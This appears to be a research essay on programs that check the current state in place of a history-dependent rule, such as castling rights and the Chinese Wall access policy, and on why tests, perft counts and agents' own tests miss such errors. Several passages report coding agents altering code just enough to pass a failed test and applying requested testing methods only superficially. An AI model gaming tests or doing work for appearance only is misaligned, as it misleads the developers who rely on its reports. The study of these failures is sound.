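The rules are identical in all three sets, and every individual move in the random games also occurs in the training data, so comparing the first two rows separates knowledge of the rules from familiarity with how people play. The error rate rose from at most 0.05% on human games to between 1% and 3.4% on random games of the same length, and the gap was wider at smaller sizes. The models evidently relied partly on patterns in human games. Longer games increased the error rate by much more.

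These scores don't show whether the models neglected the past specifically, because a misplaced pawn makes a state wrong just as a lost castling right does. Walker and Lyons suggest that targeted tests of castling and en passant might reveal further weaknesses. The task also required the models to include castling rights in their answers, so they didn't have to realize that a chess program needs to store them.

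### From predicting sequences to writing code

A model that predicts a sequence has to keep hold of the relevant history at every step. A programmer has to write the update only once, after which the computer repeats it without error. For the white king, the update could be a single line:

```
king_moved = king_moved or (moving_piece == WHITE_KING)
```

This line works as well after five hundred moves as after five. A model that would lose track of the king in a long game can still write it, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited most of its games of generalized chess but wrote an accurate program for the rules. Weak tracking is therefore unlikely to explain a missing flag in a first draft.

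Losing track of earlier moves could do more harm during testing. An agent that writes its own tests has to work out the correct result for each one. If it loses track of a long game and expects castling to be legal after the king has moved and returned, correct code will fail the test. The agent then has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, Claude changed only the code in 18 of its 22 successful revisions and only the test in three. An agent with the same tendency could remove a correct flag to satisfy a mistaken test.

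The order-book and chess models were trained from scratch on sequences and were never given a written rule, so they are closer to the network that sorted stars from moons than to coding agents. Their results show that a model can do very well on ordinary sequences while representing the underlying state incorrectly, and that comparing histories or changing the style of play can expose this. They don't show how often an agent given a written rule would write the wrong check.

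Wang and colleagues' letter experiment comes closer, because it used general language models and sometimes gave them the rule. But the models had to produce letters, not a program. A rule that depends on the last eight letters, with three possible letters, can distinguish up to 3⁸ = 6,561 recent histories, whereas a program needs only one bit to remember whether the king has moved. Even the eight-letter rule would be easy to program as a lookup table, so a model's failure to follow it unaided doesn't show that the model would get the code wrong.

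## Do the usual tests catch the error?

A test catches the error only if it reaches a case where the check on the current state gives a different answer from the history-dependent rule. Suppose a chess program lets White castle whenever the king and rook are on their home squares, the squares between them are empty, and Black attacks none of the squares on the king's path. The program is wrong only when all these conditions hold but the king or rook has moved and come back.

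The test also has to check the right output. Many tests replay recorded games and check that the program accepts each move and produces the right next position. Recorded games contain only legal moves, so a program that wrongly allows castling after the king has moved would pass no matter how many games were replayed. To find the error, a tester has to compare the program's full list of legal moves with a correct list, as Lehrach and colleagues did, or try the illegal move and check that the program rejects it. Replaying games works better for finding rules that are too strict, because a program that wrongly forbids castling will reject a move that somebody played.

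Errors that ordinary play seldom triggers are much harder to catch than the ones that made some Boardwalk programs end a game after its first move.

### Random games and rare rules

In July 2026, Aguilar Martín measured what developers can miss when they test a generated program only on games played with random moves. The experiments used Lehrach and colleagues' generalized chess, which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. In the basic version, the game is a draw if both generals survive 100 single moves. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces at that point wins. The rule is history-dependent because the same board can occur after 60 moves or after 100. However, the game's state already included a move counter.

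The added rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. It matters more in games between players who plan ahead, because they don't lose their generals early. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half of those games. That may be too high, because in two other measurements such players reached the move limit in only 43% and 27.5% of games.

Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a version of the game without the rule to isolate its effect. A planning program used this version to choose its moves against an opponent that had the complete rules. Over 2,400 games, the program scored 0.404 on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. It scored 0.495 when both sides had the complete rules. Omitting the rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091 points per game, although the incomplete version was correct for at least 98% of the positions the planner considered.

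Programs written by a language model did worse still. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the addition, and it could revise each one up to five times to make it match a sample of random games. This test caught the omission only when the sample included a game that the missing rule had decided. Ten programs had at least one such game in their samples, and all ten failed. Nine others had none and passed, but they scored only 0.345 in play. The last program failed because it got the basic game wrong.

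Aguilar Martín sums this up in a formula:

expected harm = play cost × (1 − *r*)^*N*

The play cost is the loss per game from the missing rule, *r* is the share of random games that the rule decides, and *N* is the number of test games. The games are independent, so the probability that the rule decides none of them is (1 − *r*)^*N*.

If the rule comes up in 2.5% of games (*r* = 0.025), the probability that it never appears in five test games is 0.975⁵, or about 0.88. Lehrach and colleagues revised their programs against five games. The probability falls to about 0.60 with 20 games and 0.08 with 100, and a tester needs 119 games for a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once. If an undetected error loses 0.091 points per game, the expected loss is about 0.080 points per game after five test games, 0.055 after 20 and 0.007 after 100.

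Changing the move limit makes the rule more or less common. The table shows the formula's results for the rates that Aguilar Martín measured at four limits.

| Move limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that 5 games miss it | Chance that 20 games miss it | Chance that 100 games miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.7% | 13% | 0.03% | Below 0.001% |
| 60 | 10.7% | 57% | 10% | 0.001% |
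| 100 | 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 97% | 87% | 51% |

The rule in this study was missing from the instructions, whereas a substitution error misapplies a rule that the agent has read. The same formula gives the chance of missing either error, because that chance depends only on how often test games reach a deciding case. For a substitution error, *r* is the share of random games with at least one decision on which the proxy and the history disagree. The 0.091 loss in play performance doesn't carry over, because it is specific to one rule and one planner.

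A tester can easily measure *r* for castling by running a correct check and a home-square check side by side in random games and counting the games in which they give different results. *r* might not be tiny, because random players often move a rook back and forth, and the random chess games in Walker and Lyons' study averaged about 330 single moves. If so, a few hundred random games might catch the error, provided that the test compares lists of legal moves.

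Rules that come up often in good play but seldom in random play may be unusual. Aguilar Martín first tried six other rules in Connect Four and generalized chess. The four that strongly affected play also decided between 12% and 75% of random games, so a modest test would catch their omission. The two rarer rules had little or no effect on play. In small games with complete instructions, every program that passed the random test was also right, or very nearly right, about the positions its planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect play.

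However, the effect on a planner's score measures harm only for someone who wants to win games. A program that lets a king castle illegally once in 10,000 games has almost no effect on that score, but it still breaks the rules. Anyone who needs correct verdicts would count every wrong one, however little it matters to strong players.

### What happens after a test fails

A failed test helps only if the agent can work out what is wrong. Aguilar Martín ran 120 more attempts with GPT-5.4 models, starting from up to 200 random games and drawing new ones for each revision. Many programs couldn't match the sampled games, so the samples must often have included games in which the missing rule made a difference. All 120 final programs still lacked the rule.

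Part of the problem might have been the error messages, which cut off long lines and didn't show the correct results. After fixing the messages, Aguilar Martín ran 12 more attempts, and all 12 programs again lacked the rule. In nine of them, everything else had been corrected. When the written instructions included the rule, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly on the first attempt.

These results come almost entirely from one family of models. The exceptions are three runs with a Qwen model, which also missed the rule, and two with Claude Sonnet. In one Claude run, the model identified the mismatched results but concluded that its draw "already matched the specification". Models can sometimes infer an unwritten rule, as Gemini 2.5 Pro must have done for the ten-offer limit in Bargaining.

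An agent that has made a substitution error is in a better position than these models, because it can find the correct rule by rereading its instructions. Reliance on written instructions stopped the models from inventing a rule, and it might lead the agent to the right repair. But the agent might also change its code just enough to pass the failed test, as models did in Ahmed and colleagues' study. These experiments don't show which is more likely, because whenever a test failed over a rule, that rule was missing from the instructions.

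### Expert games and adversarial search

If strong players reach situations that random players don't, a few expert games can improve a test considerably. Aguilar Martín shows this with Beacon, a two-player game designed for the purpose. Each player has a secret number, 0 or 1. In each of eight rounds, each player has one safe move, which depends on their number and the round. Any other move loses immediately. In a final round, the players guess each other's number, which they can work out from the earlier moves. Players who know the rules always survive to the final round, but two players who move randomly both survive with probability (½)¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000.

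Aguilar Martín then wrote a faulty program by hand that calculates the wrong number in the final round but is correct everywhere else. It made no errors in 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games. Against a correct program it lost all 1,200 games, whereas two correct programs always draw. Replacing one of the random games with a game between planners that had the true rules revealed the fault. That game reached the final round and produced four errors.

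Expert games would probably expose the castling error less often than random games, because a strong player seldom moves a rook out and back while castling is still possible. Expert games do help test rules that good play brings into effect, such as the move limit in generalized chess.

A tester can also search for an error deliberately. In Beacon, a depth-first search found the error after 17 positions. This was unusually easy because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves only one path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows quickly with each move, and a search that stops early can miss errors in the positions it didn't reach.

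A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can narrow the search. For castling, the tester would look for a short game after which the home-square check allows the move but the written rule forbids it, and would soon find one in which a rook leaves its square and returns. A second game that reaches the same position without moving the rook would complete an aliased pair, which is also useful for scoring. But this method finds only the shortcuts that the tester thinks of. For example, a program that records when a rook leaves h1 but not when an enemy piece captures it there would pass a test aimed at the home-square check.

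### Counting every sequence of moves

Chess programmers have a standard test called *perft*. The program counts all sequences of legal moves of a given length from a chosen position, and the programmer compares the total with a known correct value. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three, counting each player's move separately. A single extra or missing move changes the total unless another error cancels it.

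Since perft covers every sequence up to the chosen length, it doesn't matter how rarely players choose the moves that reveal an error. What matters is how many moves the shortest revealing sequence needs. Take the position after 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.g3 g6 3.Bg2 Bg7, in which White may castle. The error now takes five half-moves to appear, where a half-move is one move by one player:

1. White's rook leaves h1.
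2. Black moves.
3. The rook returns to h1.
4. Black moves.
5. White castles illegally.

A program that checks only the home squares gives correct totals for one to four half-moves but a wrong total for five, so a programmer who stops testing at four would not see the error.

The starting position is a much worse place to begin the count. White also has to clear f1 and g1, so the illegal castling appears at half-move 9 at the earliest. One example is 1.Nh3 b6 2.Rg1 Bb7 3.Rh1 Bxg2 4.Bxg2 a6 5.O-O, where White castles (O-O) with the h1 rook after it has moved and returned. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² sequences of nine half-moves, and a program that counted 100 million per second would need nearly seven hours. Storing the totals for repeated positions makes the count faster, but a programmer who stops at eight half-moves would still miss the error.

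A similar mistake with en passant shows up much sooner. Suppose a program lets a pawn capture en passant whenever an enemy pawn stands beside it on the right rank, without checking that the enemy pawn has only just advanced. After 1.e4 d5 2.e5 a6, it would allow 3.exd6, although Black's d-pawn advanced one turn too early to be captured this way. The illegal capture is again the fifth half-move, but this time from the opening position, which has only about 4.9 million sequences of that length. The same count would therefore expose this substitution error within seconds but miss the other one.

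Perft can catch the error even sooner if the starting position specifies castling rights. A programmer can load a FEN record that has the king and rook on their home squares but no castling rights. A program that ignores the castling rights in the record will then generate an illegal castling move immediately. This doesn't test whether the program cancels the right when a rook moves, so the programmer still needs the five half-move test from a position where castling is legal.

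Perft can't check rules about repetition, however long the sequences are, because by convention it keeps counting through positions that have occurred three times and past the fifty-move limit. A program with no memory of earlier positions therefore gets every total right. Acher and Jézéquel treat matching totals as strong evidence that a program generates moves correctly. That is reasonable for castling if the test began from suitable positions and went deep enough, but matching totals are no evidence that the program handles draws by repetition correctly.

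### A repetition error in 8,568 games

XiangqiBench, the Chinese chess benchmark with the faulty repetition rule, shows that such an error can go unnoticed for a long time. In its games, a language model tries to force checkmate against a computer defender. The software never applied the rule that a player loses by repeating a position while giving check on every move.

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* traces the fault to one function. After each move, the software used this function to record whether the player to move was attacking the enemy general. The turn had already passed to the opponent, so the function checked the wrong player. A legal move never leaves the mover's own general under attack, so the stored value was always "No".

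This fault mislabelled 6,034 checkmates as stalemates, but a stalemated player also loses in Chinese chess, so the recorded winner was still correct. Only 138 of the 8,568 games ended in repetition, including the 43 with continuous checking. In 23 of those 43, the model was giving check and counted as unsuccessful whether the game was scored as a draw or a loss. In the other 20, the defender was giving check, and the model should have received a win instead of a draw. These corrections raised the models' average success rate from 3.83% to 4.15% in the version of the test that let them see the board.

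The wrong score affected about 0.23% of games, so checking the scores of 100 randomly chosen games would have had a 79% chance of missing the error. Eighteen of the 20 affected games began from the same position. The usual strong chess engine couldn't load that position, so a simpler program defended it. Against the usual engine, the error would almost never have changed a score.

A test of the variable would have caught the fault on the first move that gave check, because the variable would have shown "No". Similarly, a tester can check castling by moving the king once and inspecting the stored castling rights, without waiting for the king to return and every other condition to hold. A person may have written the XiangqiBench code, so the case illustrates how tests miss this kind of error, but it isn't evidence of how often coding agents make it.

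### Do the agents' own tests help?

Coding agents usually write and run their own tests before they report a task finished. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied how far such tests can be trusted. They took 280 series of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and gave them to ten agents, including some running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent didn't see the results.

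On average, the agents finished 51% of the series with all hidden tests passing. They submitted their work when their own tests passed, but these tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. A request that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

Cuadron and Gupta also asked ten models to review finished code. Each model saw 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones, in pairs that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers' verdicts were right 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, while the GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The reviewers' tests distinguished the wrong program from the correct one in only 4–19% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

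The requests covered ordinary Python development, so these figures don't measure how well agents would test a history-dependent rule. Judging by them, though, a second agent asked to review the code probably wouldn't catch the error reliably. Outside feedback helped more. Telling agents once that verification had failed, then giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%. With two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

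An agent's tests can miss its mistakes when both come from the same misunderstanding. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system written entirely by AI, reports a case in which the code for writing to arrays and the code for reading them used the same wrong formula, so the two errors cancelled out. Faults like this appeared only when data reached code that the agent hadn't written, or when a test compared the data with an independently calculated value.

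An agent that mistakes the home-square check for the castling rule could easily write two tests that confirm its mistake. One puts the king and rook on their home squares and expects castling to be legal. The other puts the king on e2 and expects castling to be illegal. Both expectations are reasonable, and both tests pass because neither includes a king or rook that has moved and returned to its home square.

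These two tests would also score well on *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The home-square check may be a single line, and either test runs it. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) notes that a test can run the same lines as a developer's test without checking the required result.

Researchers can measure tests more strictly by putting small deliberate faults into copies of a program, called *mutants*, and counting how many mutants the tests detect. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that agents' tests detected significantly more mutants than tests written by people. The advantage was smaller on large projects, where Codex only matched the human tests. Some of the agents' tests were worthless because they still passed after the researchers replaced the function under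 test with an empty one.

But a good mutation score doesn't rule out a substitution error. Mutants are altered copies of the existing code, so if the code has no `king_moved` flag, no mutant can have a broken one. If the tests' expected results were copied from the program's current output, the tests may even detect every change to a faulty castling rule and still pass on the faulty rule itself.

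The measure is more useful when researchers plant faults in a correct program for the agent to find. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) does this with chip designs. Agents failed to audit one of the designs properly in 29 runs, and in 26 of these they missed at least one of ten planted faults. The specification described the affected behaviour, but random inputs rarely triggered it. The agents' tests were usually correct but incomplete, and they rarely rejected the correct design. A home-square check planted in a correct chess program would pose a similar challenge.

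### Does it help to name a testing technique?

A developer might try to improve an agent's tests by asking for a better method. In September 2026, Luu, in *agentic testing*, compared 26 short instructions and four longer guides on the task of implementing the Zstd compression format in Rust. The instructions named methods such as test-driven development, random testing and formal proof. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did the task 160 times for each instruction, and hidden tests decided whether each program was correct.

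Agents with no instructions about testing did better than average. When Luu named a technique, agents mostly used it superficially and relied on the simple tests they would have written anyway. With formal proof tools, for example, they tended to prove facts about arithmetic, which seldom caused bugs.

Zstd requires a program to reverse the order of certain bits between writing and reading, and agents often forgot to do so. Their tests missed the mistake because they used palindromes, which are the same in both directions. In one run, the agent identified the reversal as a risk, derived the correct behaviour separately and reviewed its code, but still wrote a palindromic test and submitted a faulty program. Castling tests have the same weakness if they only use games where no piece has returned to its home square.

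In random testing, most agents fed their programs random bytes, which the programs rejected as invalid. Only 10 of the 160 runs generated random data with a valid structure, and half of those found real bugs. For a history-dependent rule, such data would be complete legal games. A test that generates random positions can't expose the error, because a position alone doesn't determine the correct verdict.

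Asking for two versions of a program and comparing them didn't help either. None of the agents wrote two complete versions. Where a comparison might have found a bug, they usually wrote the same code twice and repeated the mistake. Two castling routines by the same agent could also share an error.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) proposes deriving tests from the written specification instead of the finished code. It uses *property-based testing*, in which the tester states a condition that should always hold and a program checks it on many generated inputs. For castling, the condition could be that White may never castle after the white king has moved. Because this condition comes from the rules, it won't repeat a mistake in the code unless the agent misreads the rules again. The test can find the error only if the king returns home in some of the generated games, so the chance of finding it still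 depends on *r*.

A short guide scored highest in Luu's comparison. It told agents to list likely mistakes and alternative readings before writing any code, and then to choose a check that would distinguish between them. For castling, that advice should lead to an aliased pair. The score is only weak evidence for the advice, because the agents ignored other parts of the guide and did no better on the bit-reversal tests. Luu also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking.

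## Does the same error occur outside games?

Ordinary software has many rules that depend on the past. A well-known one, described in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989), controls which confidential files a market analyst may read. Analysts may not advise a company if they have inside information about its competitor. The firm sorts its files by company and groups competitors into classes. An analyst may read any company's files first, but may never read those of another company in the same class afterward. For example, an analyst who has read Oil Company A's files may still read Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's.

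A correct check compares the requested file with every file the analyst has ever read. A plausible shortcut compares it with the analyst's current clients:

```
def may_read_correct(user, file):
    return all(old.company == file.company or old.sector != file.sector
               for old in files_ever_read[user])

def may_read_shortcut(user, file):
    return all(client == file.company or sector[client] != file.sector
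               for client in current_clients[user])
```

The two functions usually agree, because analysts mostly read their own clients' files. They differ after a reassignment. If an analyst studied Oil Company A's files last year but now works only for banks, the shortcut lets them open Oil Company B's files, which the policy forbids. The shortcut can also be too strict. It blocks an analyst who has just joined the Oil Company A team, but hasn't opened any of its files, from switching to Oil Company B, which the policy still permits.

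In castling, a mix of wrong permissions and wrong refusals would point to ordinary bugs, but here one would expect both from a check on the current state. To recognize a substitution error, one has to work out which mistakes the particular check would cause.

Brewer and Nash give an example that amounts to an aliased pair. User-A has clearance for one company in each of three sectors. A colleague falls ill, and management wants User-A to give up their own client in one sector and take over the colleague's. This is permissible only if User-A hasn't yet opened the old client's files, and the list of clearances doesn't show whether they have. Brewer and Nash use the example against the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that decides access from labels on people and files.

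Their model keeps a table with an entry for each pair of analyst and file, and the entry is true if the analyst "has, or has had, access" to the file. Enforcing the rule for reading files takes much less memory. An analyst can read the files of at most one company in each class, so the program only has to store that company, or "none", for each class. With three classes of three companies each, every class has four possible values, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations per analyst, however many files there are.

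Loose wording of the policy can also suggest the shortcut. Brewer and Nash write in their introduction that access depends on "what data the subject already holds access rights to", which a reader could take to mean rights held today. Their formal definition rules out this reading with the words "has had", as does a University of Texas lecture, *The Chinese Wall Policy*, which requires that the person "has never accessed" a competitor's information. A coding agent that took the shortcut would therefore be making a substitution error if it had the definition or the lecture's version, but not if it had only the introduction.

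### Contracts and workflows

In other kinds of software, too, a developer can check the current state in place of the history. Suppose a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, should pay each account 100 tokens once. A developer might check that the account's balance is zero instead of checking that it has never received the payment. The owner could then send the tokens to another account and claim again. The blockchain keeps every past transaction, but the contract's code can't search them, so the developer has to store a list of paid accounts in the contract.

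A company might require that the person who submitted an invoice can't also approve it. If each invoice has an "owner" field, a program could check that the approver isn't the owner. But if somebody transfers the invoice to a colleague, the original submitter can then approve it. Business software often logs who submitted each document, so an agent could apply the rule correctly by reading the log instead of the owner field.

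In both examples the shortcut is easy to write and usually right, but we can't infer from that how often coding agents take it. The closest measurements come from studies of language models translating written requirements into logic.

### Translating English into temporal logic

Most of these studies use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which in its usual form looks forward in time with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". An author can still express a rule about the past by giving an event a lasting consequence. In the two formulas below, the arrow means "implies":

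```
always (reads A → always not reads B)
always (reads A → not reads B)
```

Under the first formula, the analyst can never read company B's files once they have read company A's. The second lacks the inner "always", so it only forbids reading both at the same step. With the past-time operators described earlier, the first formula is equivalent to "always (once reads A → not reads B)". Deleting "once" gives the second formula, because it changes the condition from "has ever read A" to "is reading A now".

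Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, because one of their datasets uses past-time logic. They gave seven models 294 English sentences about the past, along with a symbol for each basic statement, and asked for the matching formulas. A program then checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference answer. The best models got 69–72% right when they built the formula from ready-made Python parts and 59–63% when they wrote it as text, although the paper's summary table lists text scores of up to 70%. The newest model in this test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which later models have since surpassed.

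Most errors came from applying an operator to the wrong part of a sentence or nesting operators in the wrong order. Models also sometimes confused "previous" with "historically". That can reduce a condition on the whole past to a condition on the previous step, but the formula still refers to the past. Danso and colleagues have no error class for writing "is now" where the sentence means "has ever been".

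They report that the wrong formulas were not consistently too strict or too permissive. Models could still have made the swap often, because its effect depends on the sentence. "Once A" is true if A is true now or was true earlier, so replacing it with "A" makes a requirement stricter, while replacing "not once A" with "not A" makes it more permissive. In a dataset with both kinds of sentence, the two effects could cancel out.

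Danso and colleagues conclude that models did slightly worse on past-time logic than on future-time logic. However, the best scores in their summary table are at least as high for past-time logic as for future-time logic. Even a clear gap would not answer the main question, which requires comparing rules about the past with equally hard rules about the present.

Whether two formulas count as equivalent also depends on the step at which they are compared. In the instructions Danso and colleagues print for the future-time task, a formula is evaluated at the first step of a sequence. Nothing has happened before that step, so "once A" and "A" are equivalent there. If past-time formulas were compared only at the first step, "is now" would therefore pass as a correct translation of "has ever been".

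The same instructions contain a mistake that resembles a substitution error. They define "p since q" so that q must be true at the current step. Under the standard meaning, which *Reelay* (2026) also uses for a monitoring tool, q may have been true only at an earlier step. The printed definition turns a condition about the past into "p and q are both true now". This is probably a typo, with the letter for one step printed in place of another. If the past-time task used the same definition, a model would have lost marks for following it.

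Danso and colleagues also tested Claude 4.5 on 56 security requirements from *VERIFY* (Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah, 2026), such as how long a login stays valid and when a user has to log in again. When given the symbols for the basic statements, the model got between 38% and 59% of the formulas right, depending on the prompt. Misplaced temporal operators were again the main problem. These requirements are much closer to ordinary software than chess is, but the results don't show how many of the misplaced operators concerned earlier events.

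### Requirements from real software documents

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six newer models each translate 15 requirements from real software specifications five times, giving 450 formulas. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. They counted 32 errors of missing logic, such as an omitted phrase, 29 badly formulated basic statements and 18 missing temporal operators. Some of the missing operators could be cases where a model replaced "has ever been" with "is now", but the category covers any missing temporal operator.

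Three individual requirements are more informative:

| Requirement | Does it depend on an earlier event? | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Permit manual override except under two special conditions | No | 17% |
| Let only the user who started a call talk, while others listen | Yes | 27% |
| After a failed setup, keep retrying until one of several things happens | Yes | 100% |

If history were the main difficulty, the first requirement should have been easier than the third. Models often failed the first because they reversed the direction of "if … then". In the second, they tended to cover only the person talking or only the people listening. Newcomb and Ochoa don't report that models replaced the person who started the call with, say, the person speaking now. Fifteen requirements are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign in these three that models struggle particularly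 with the past.

A formula can also be correct without tracking the history that the requirement depends on. In the call requirement, a model can define a basic statement, "this user started the call", that is true or false at each step, so the formula needs no operator for the past. The finished program still has to remember who started the call, and a programmer could wrongly set that value from the current list of participants. A study that supplies the basic statements in advance can hide the same difficulty.

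Other studies report results that can't answer the question:

- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements, with particular trouble where the text only implied the timing.
- *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports 28% accuracy for its own system and 7–15% for general models from 2024, and groups some of its results by the complexity of the formula.
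- *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that accuracy falls as formulas become larger and more deeply nested and as the English text gets longer.

None of these figures separates rules about the past from rules about the present. Longer formulas may contain more conditions about the past, but they also contain more conditions of other kinds. An earlier system, *nl2spec* (2023), had models explain which phrase in a requirement produced which part of the formula. Such an explanation would make it easier to notice when a model omits a phrase like "has ever", but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

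It is also unclear how well results about logic carry over to code. Danso and colleagues found that models did considerably better when the task looked like completing a Python program, so coding agents might outperform these figures. But they might also do worse, because an agent writing ordinary code has to create a variable to record what happened and update it in the right places, whereas a formula can simply use "once".

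### Do people make the same swap?

If people also make this error, part of the cause may be how rules are worded or how hard they are to formalize. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) reports a four-round study of how people understand LTL. Three rounds tested 90, 57 and 11 students from a logic course, and one tested 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. In the last three rounds, they also judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula.

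Writing formulas was the hardest task. In the last three rounds, the students got 47% of their formulas wrong in each of their two rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong in theirs. Error rates for translating formulas into English were lower, at 15–24%.

The most common writing error was a missing "always", which occurred in 64 of 398 answers. Greenman and colleagues' guide to classifying errors gives the example of writing "always (x → y)" instead of "always (x → always y)". The second Chinese Wall formula has the same omission, so people can make a mistake equivalent to replacing "has ever happened" with "is happening now". But the published totals combine this mistake with a different one, leaving out "always" at the beginning.

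Another of their findings suggests why checking only the current state might seem safe. Some students assumed that a light stays on or off unless the formula makes it change. If a condition stayed true forever once it became true, checking whether it is true now would give the same answer as checking whether it has ever been true. Someone who assumes that analysts keep their clients forever would therefore see nothing wrong with checking current assignments. In some checkers variants, the language models that Świechowski and colleagues tested similarly kept facts that no rule renewed.

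Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected more than 3,000 further responses from three groups of students and a group of specialists, most of whom had attended a research symposium. They found a new error, in which people describe the end of a sequence correctly but forget to restrict the beginning. Asked to write that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people wrote a formula meaning "at some step red is on, and it is never on again". This formula allows red to have been on at earlier steps too. Both students and specialists made this mistake.

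Participants who didn't rule out earlier events may have ignored history, or they may have misunderstood the operator "eventually". The 2022 study suggests that people may think it picks out the *first* step at which red is on. If it did, their formula would be correct, so these participants may have thought about the earlier steps.

The two studies show that people who know the logic make related mistakes on short, simple sentences. Neither used past-time operators or involved writing ordinary code, so they don't show how often a programmer would write the current-clients shortcut. Danso and colleagues built their future-time dataset from Greenman and colleagues' questions, and their best models got roughly 61–72% right, compared with 53% for the students and 72% for the researchers. The exact questions and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think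 that such errors are peculiar to models. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so a shared error could have come from people.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses the catalogue of human errors to check formulas written by a model. Its program alters the model's formulas to include typical human mistakes, then finds sequences of events that satisfy one candidate formula but not another. A person decides which sequences the rule should allow, and the program discards the candidates that don't match. In a trial, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 such decisions, depending on the number of candidates.

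For the Chinese Wall, one such sequence would be an analyst reading Oil Company A's files on Monday and Oil Company B's on Friday. Anyone who understands the policy can reject that sequence without reading a formula. But if every candidate were missing the inner "always", the program would have no basis for presenting it to the user.

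## How should an experiment be built to isolate the error?

Existing studies compare different games or requirements, so their rules about the past also differ from their rules about the present in length, difficulty and familiarity. An experimenter could remove most of these differences by giving coding agents two versions of an invented game that differ in a single sentence. Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed below.

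### A matched pair of rules

Both versions share this text:

> South and North play on a board with columns a–e and rows 1–5. South's warden starts on c1 and its scouts on a1 and e1. North's warden starts on c5 and its scouts on a5 and e5. South goes first, and the players take turns moving one piece. Any piece can step one square horizontally or vertically to an empty square. A warden can also move by vaulting to any empty square in row 3. A player wins when their warden reaches the opponent's starting row. A player who cannot move loses.

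Each version then adds one condition:

- **History version:** "A warden may vault only if it has never moved before."
- **Present version:** "A warden may vault only if no enemy shares its row."

Both sentences have 11 words. If the program already has functions for finding pieces, each condition also takes three lines of code:

```
# History version
moved = {"South": False, "North": False}             # starting state
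moved[player] = moved[player] or piece == "warden"   # after every move
can_vault = not moved[player]                        # listing legal moves

# Present version
row = warden_row(board, player)                      # listing legal moves
enemies = enemy_squares(board, player)               # listing legal moves
can_vault = all(square.row != row for square in enemies)
```

The proxy in the history version is whether the warden stands on its starting square. Two short games form an aliased pair:

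- **Game 1:** South a1–a2, North a5–a4, South a2–a1, North a4–a5.
- **Game 2:** South c1–c2, North a5–a4, South c2–c1, North a4–a5.

Both games end in the starting position with South to move. South's warden may vault after Game 1 but not after Game 2, because it moved during Game 2. A program that checks only whether the warden is on its starting square allows the vault after both games. The games have the same number of moves, so a program can't tell them apart by counting moves.

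With castling, it was hard to tell a substitution from an omission because the description of the move includes the original squares. The vaulting rule doesn't mention the starting square, so the two errors produce different behaviour. Once South's warden has stepped to c2, a program that omits the condition lets it vault from there, while a program that substitutes a starting-square check doesn't. A program that has a flag but never sets it behaves like one that omits the condition, so someone would have to read the code to tell those two apart.

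The present version needs a proxy too, or agents could take a shortcut in only one version. One candidate checks for enemies only on the squares directly beside the warden. If South's warden is on c2 and a North scout is on a2, this check allows the vault although the rule forbids it. Like the starting-square check, it can wrongly allow a vault but never wrongly forbid one. The experimenter should run each proxy alongside the correct rule in random games, and adjust the board or the number of scouts until both proxies are wrong about equally often.

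Both conditions concern which moves are legal, because some parts of a game may be harder than others. In simulation tests by Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the legal moves fully correctly in only 83.9% of cases, well below its accuracy in predicting the next state. Comparing a history-dependent rule about legal moves with a current-state rule about scoring would therefore be unwise.

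### What if history rules simply need more code?

Two rules with the same number of lines can still differ in how hard they are to program. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build games from design documents, suggests a finer comparison. It records which stored values each rule reads and changes, what triggers each change and what the new value is. The vaulting rules differ by this measure, because the history version has to change a stored value whenever a warden moves and the present version changes none. An agent might forget the update because it belongs in another part of the program, not because it concerns the past.

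A third version of the game can test this:

> Each warden carries a lamp. The lamp is lit at the start and goes out for good when the warden moves. A warden may vault only if its lamp is lit.

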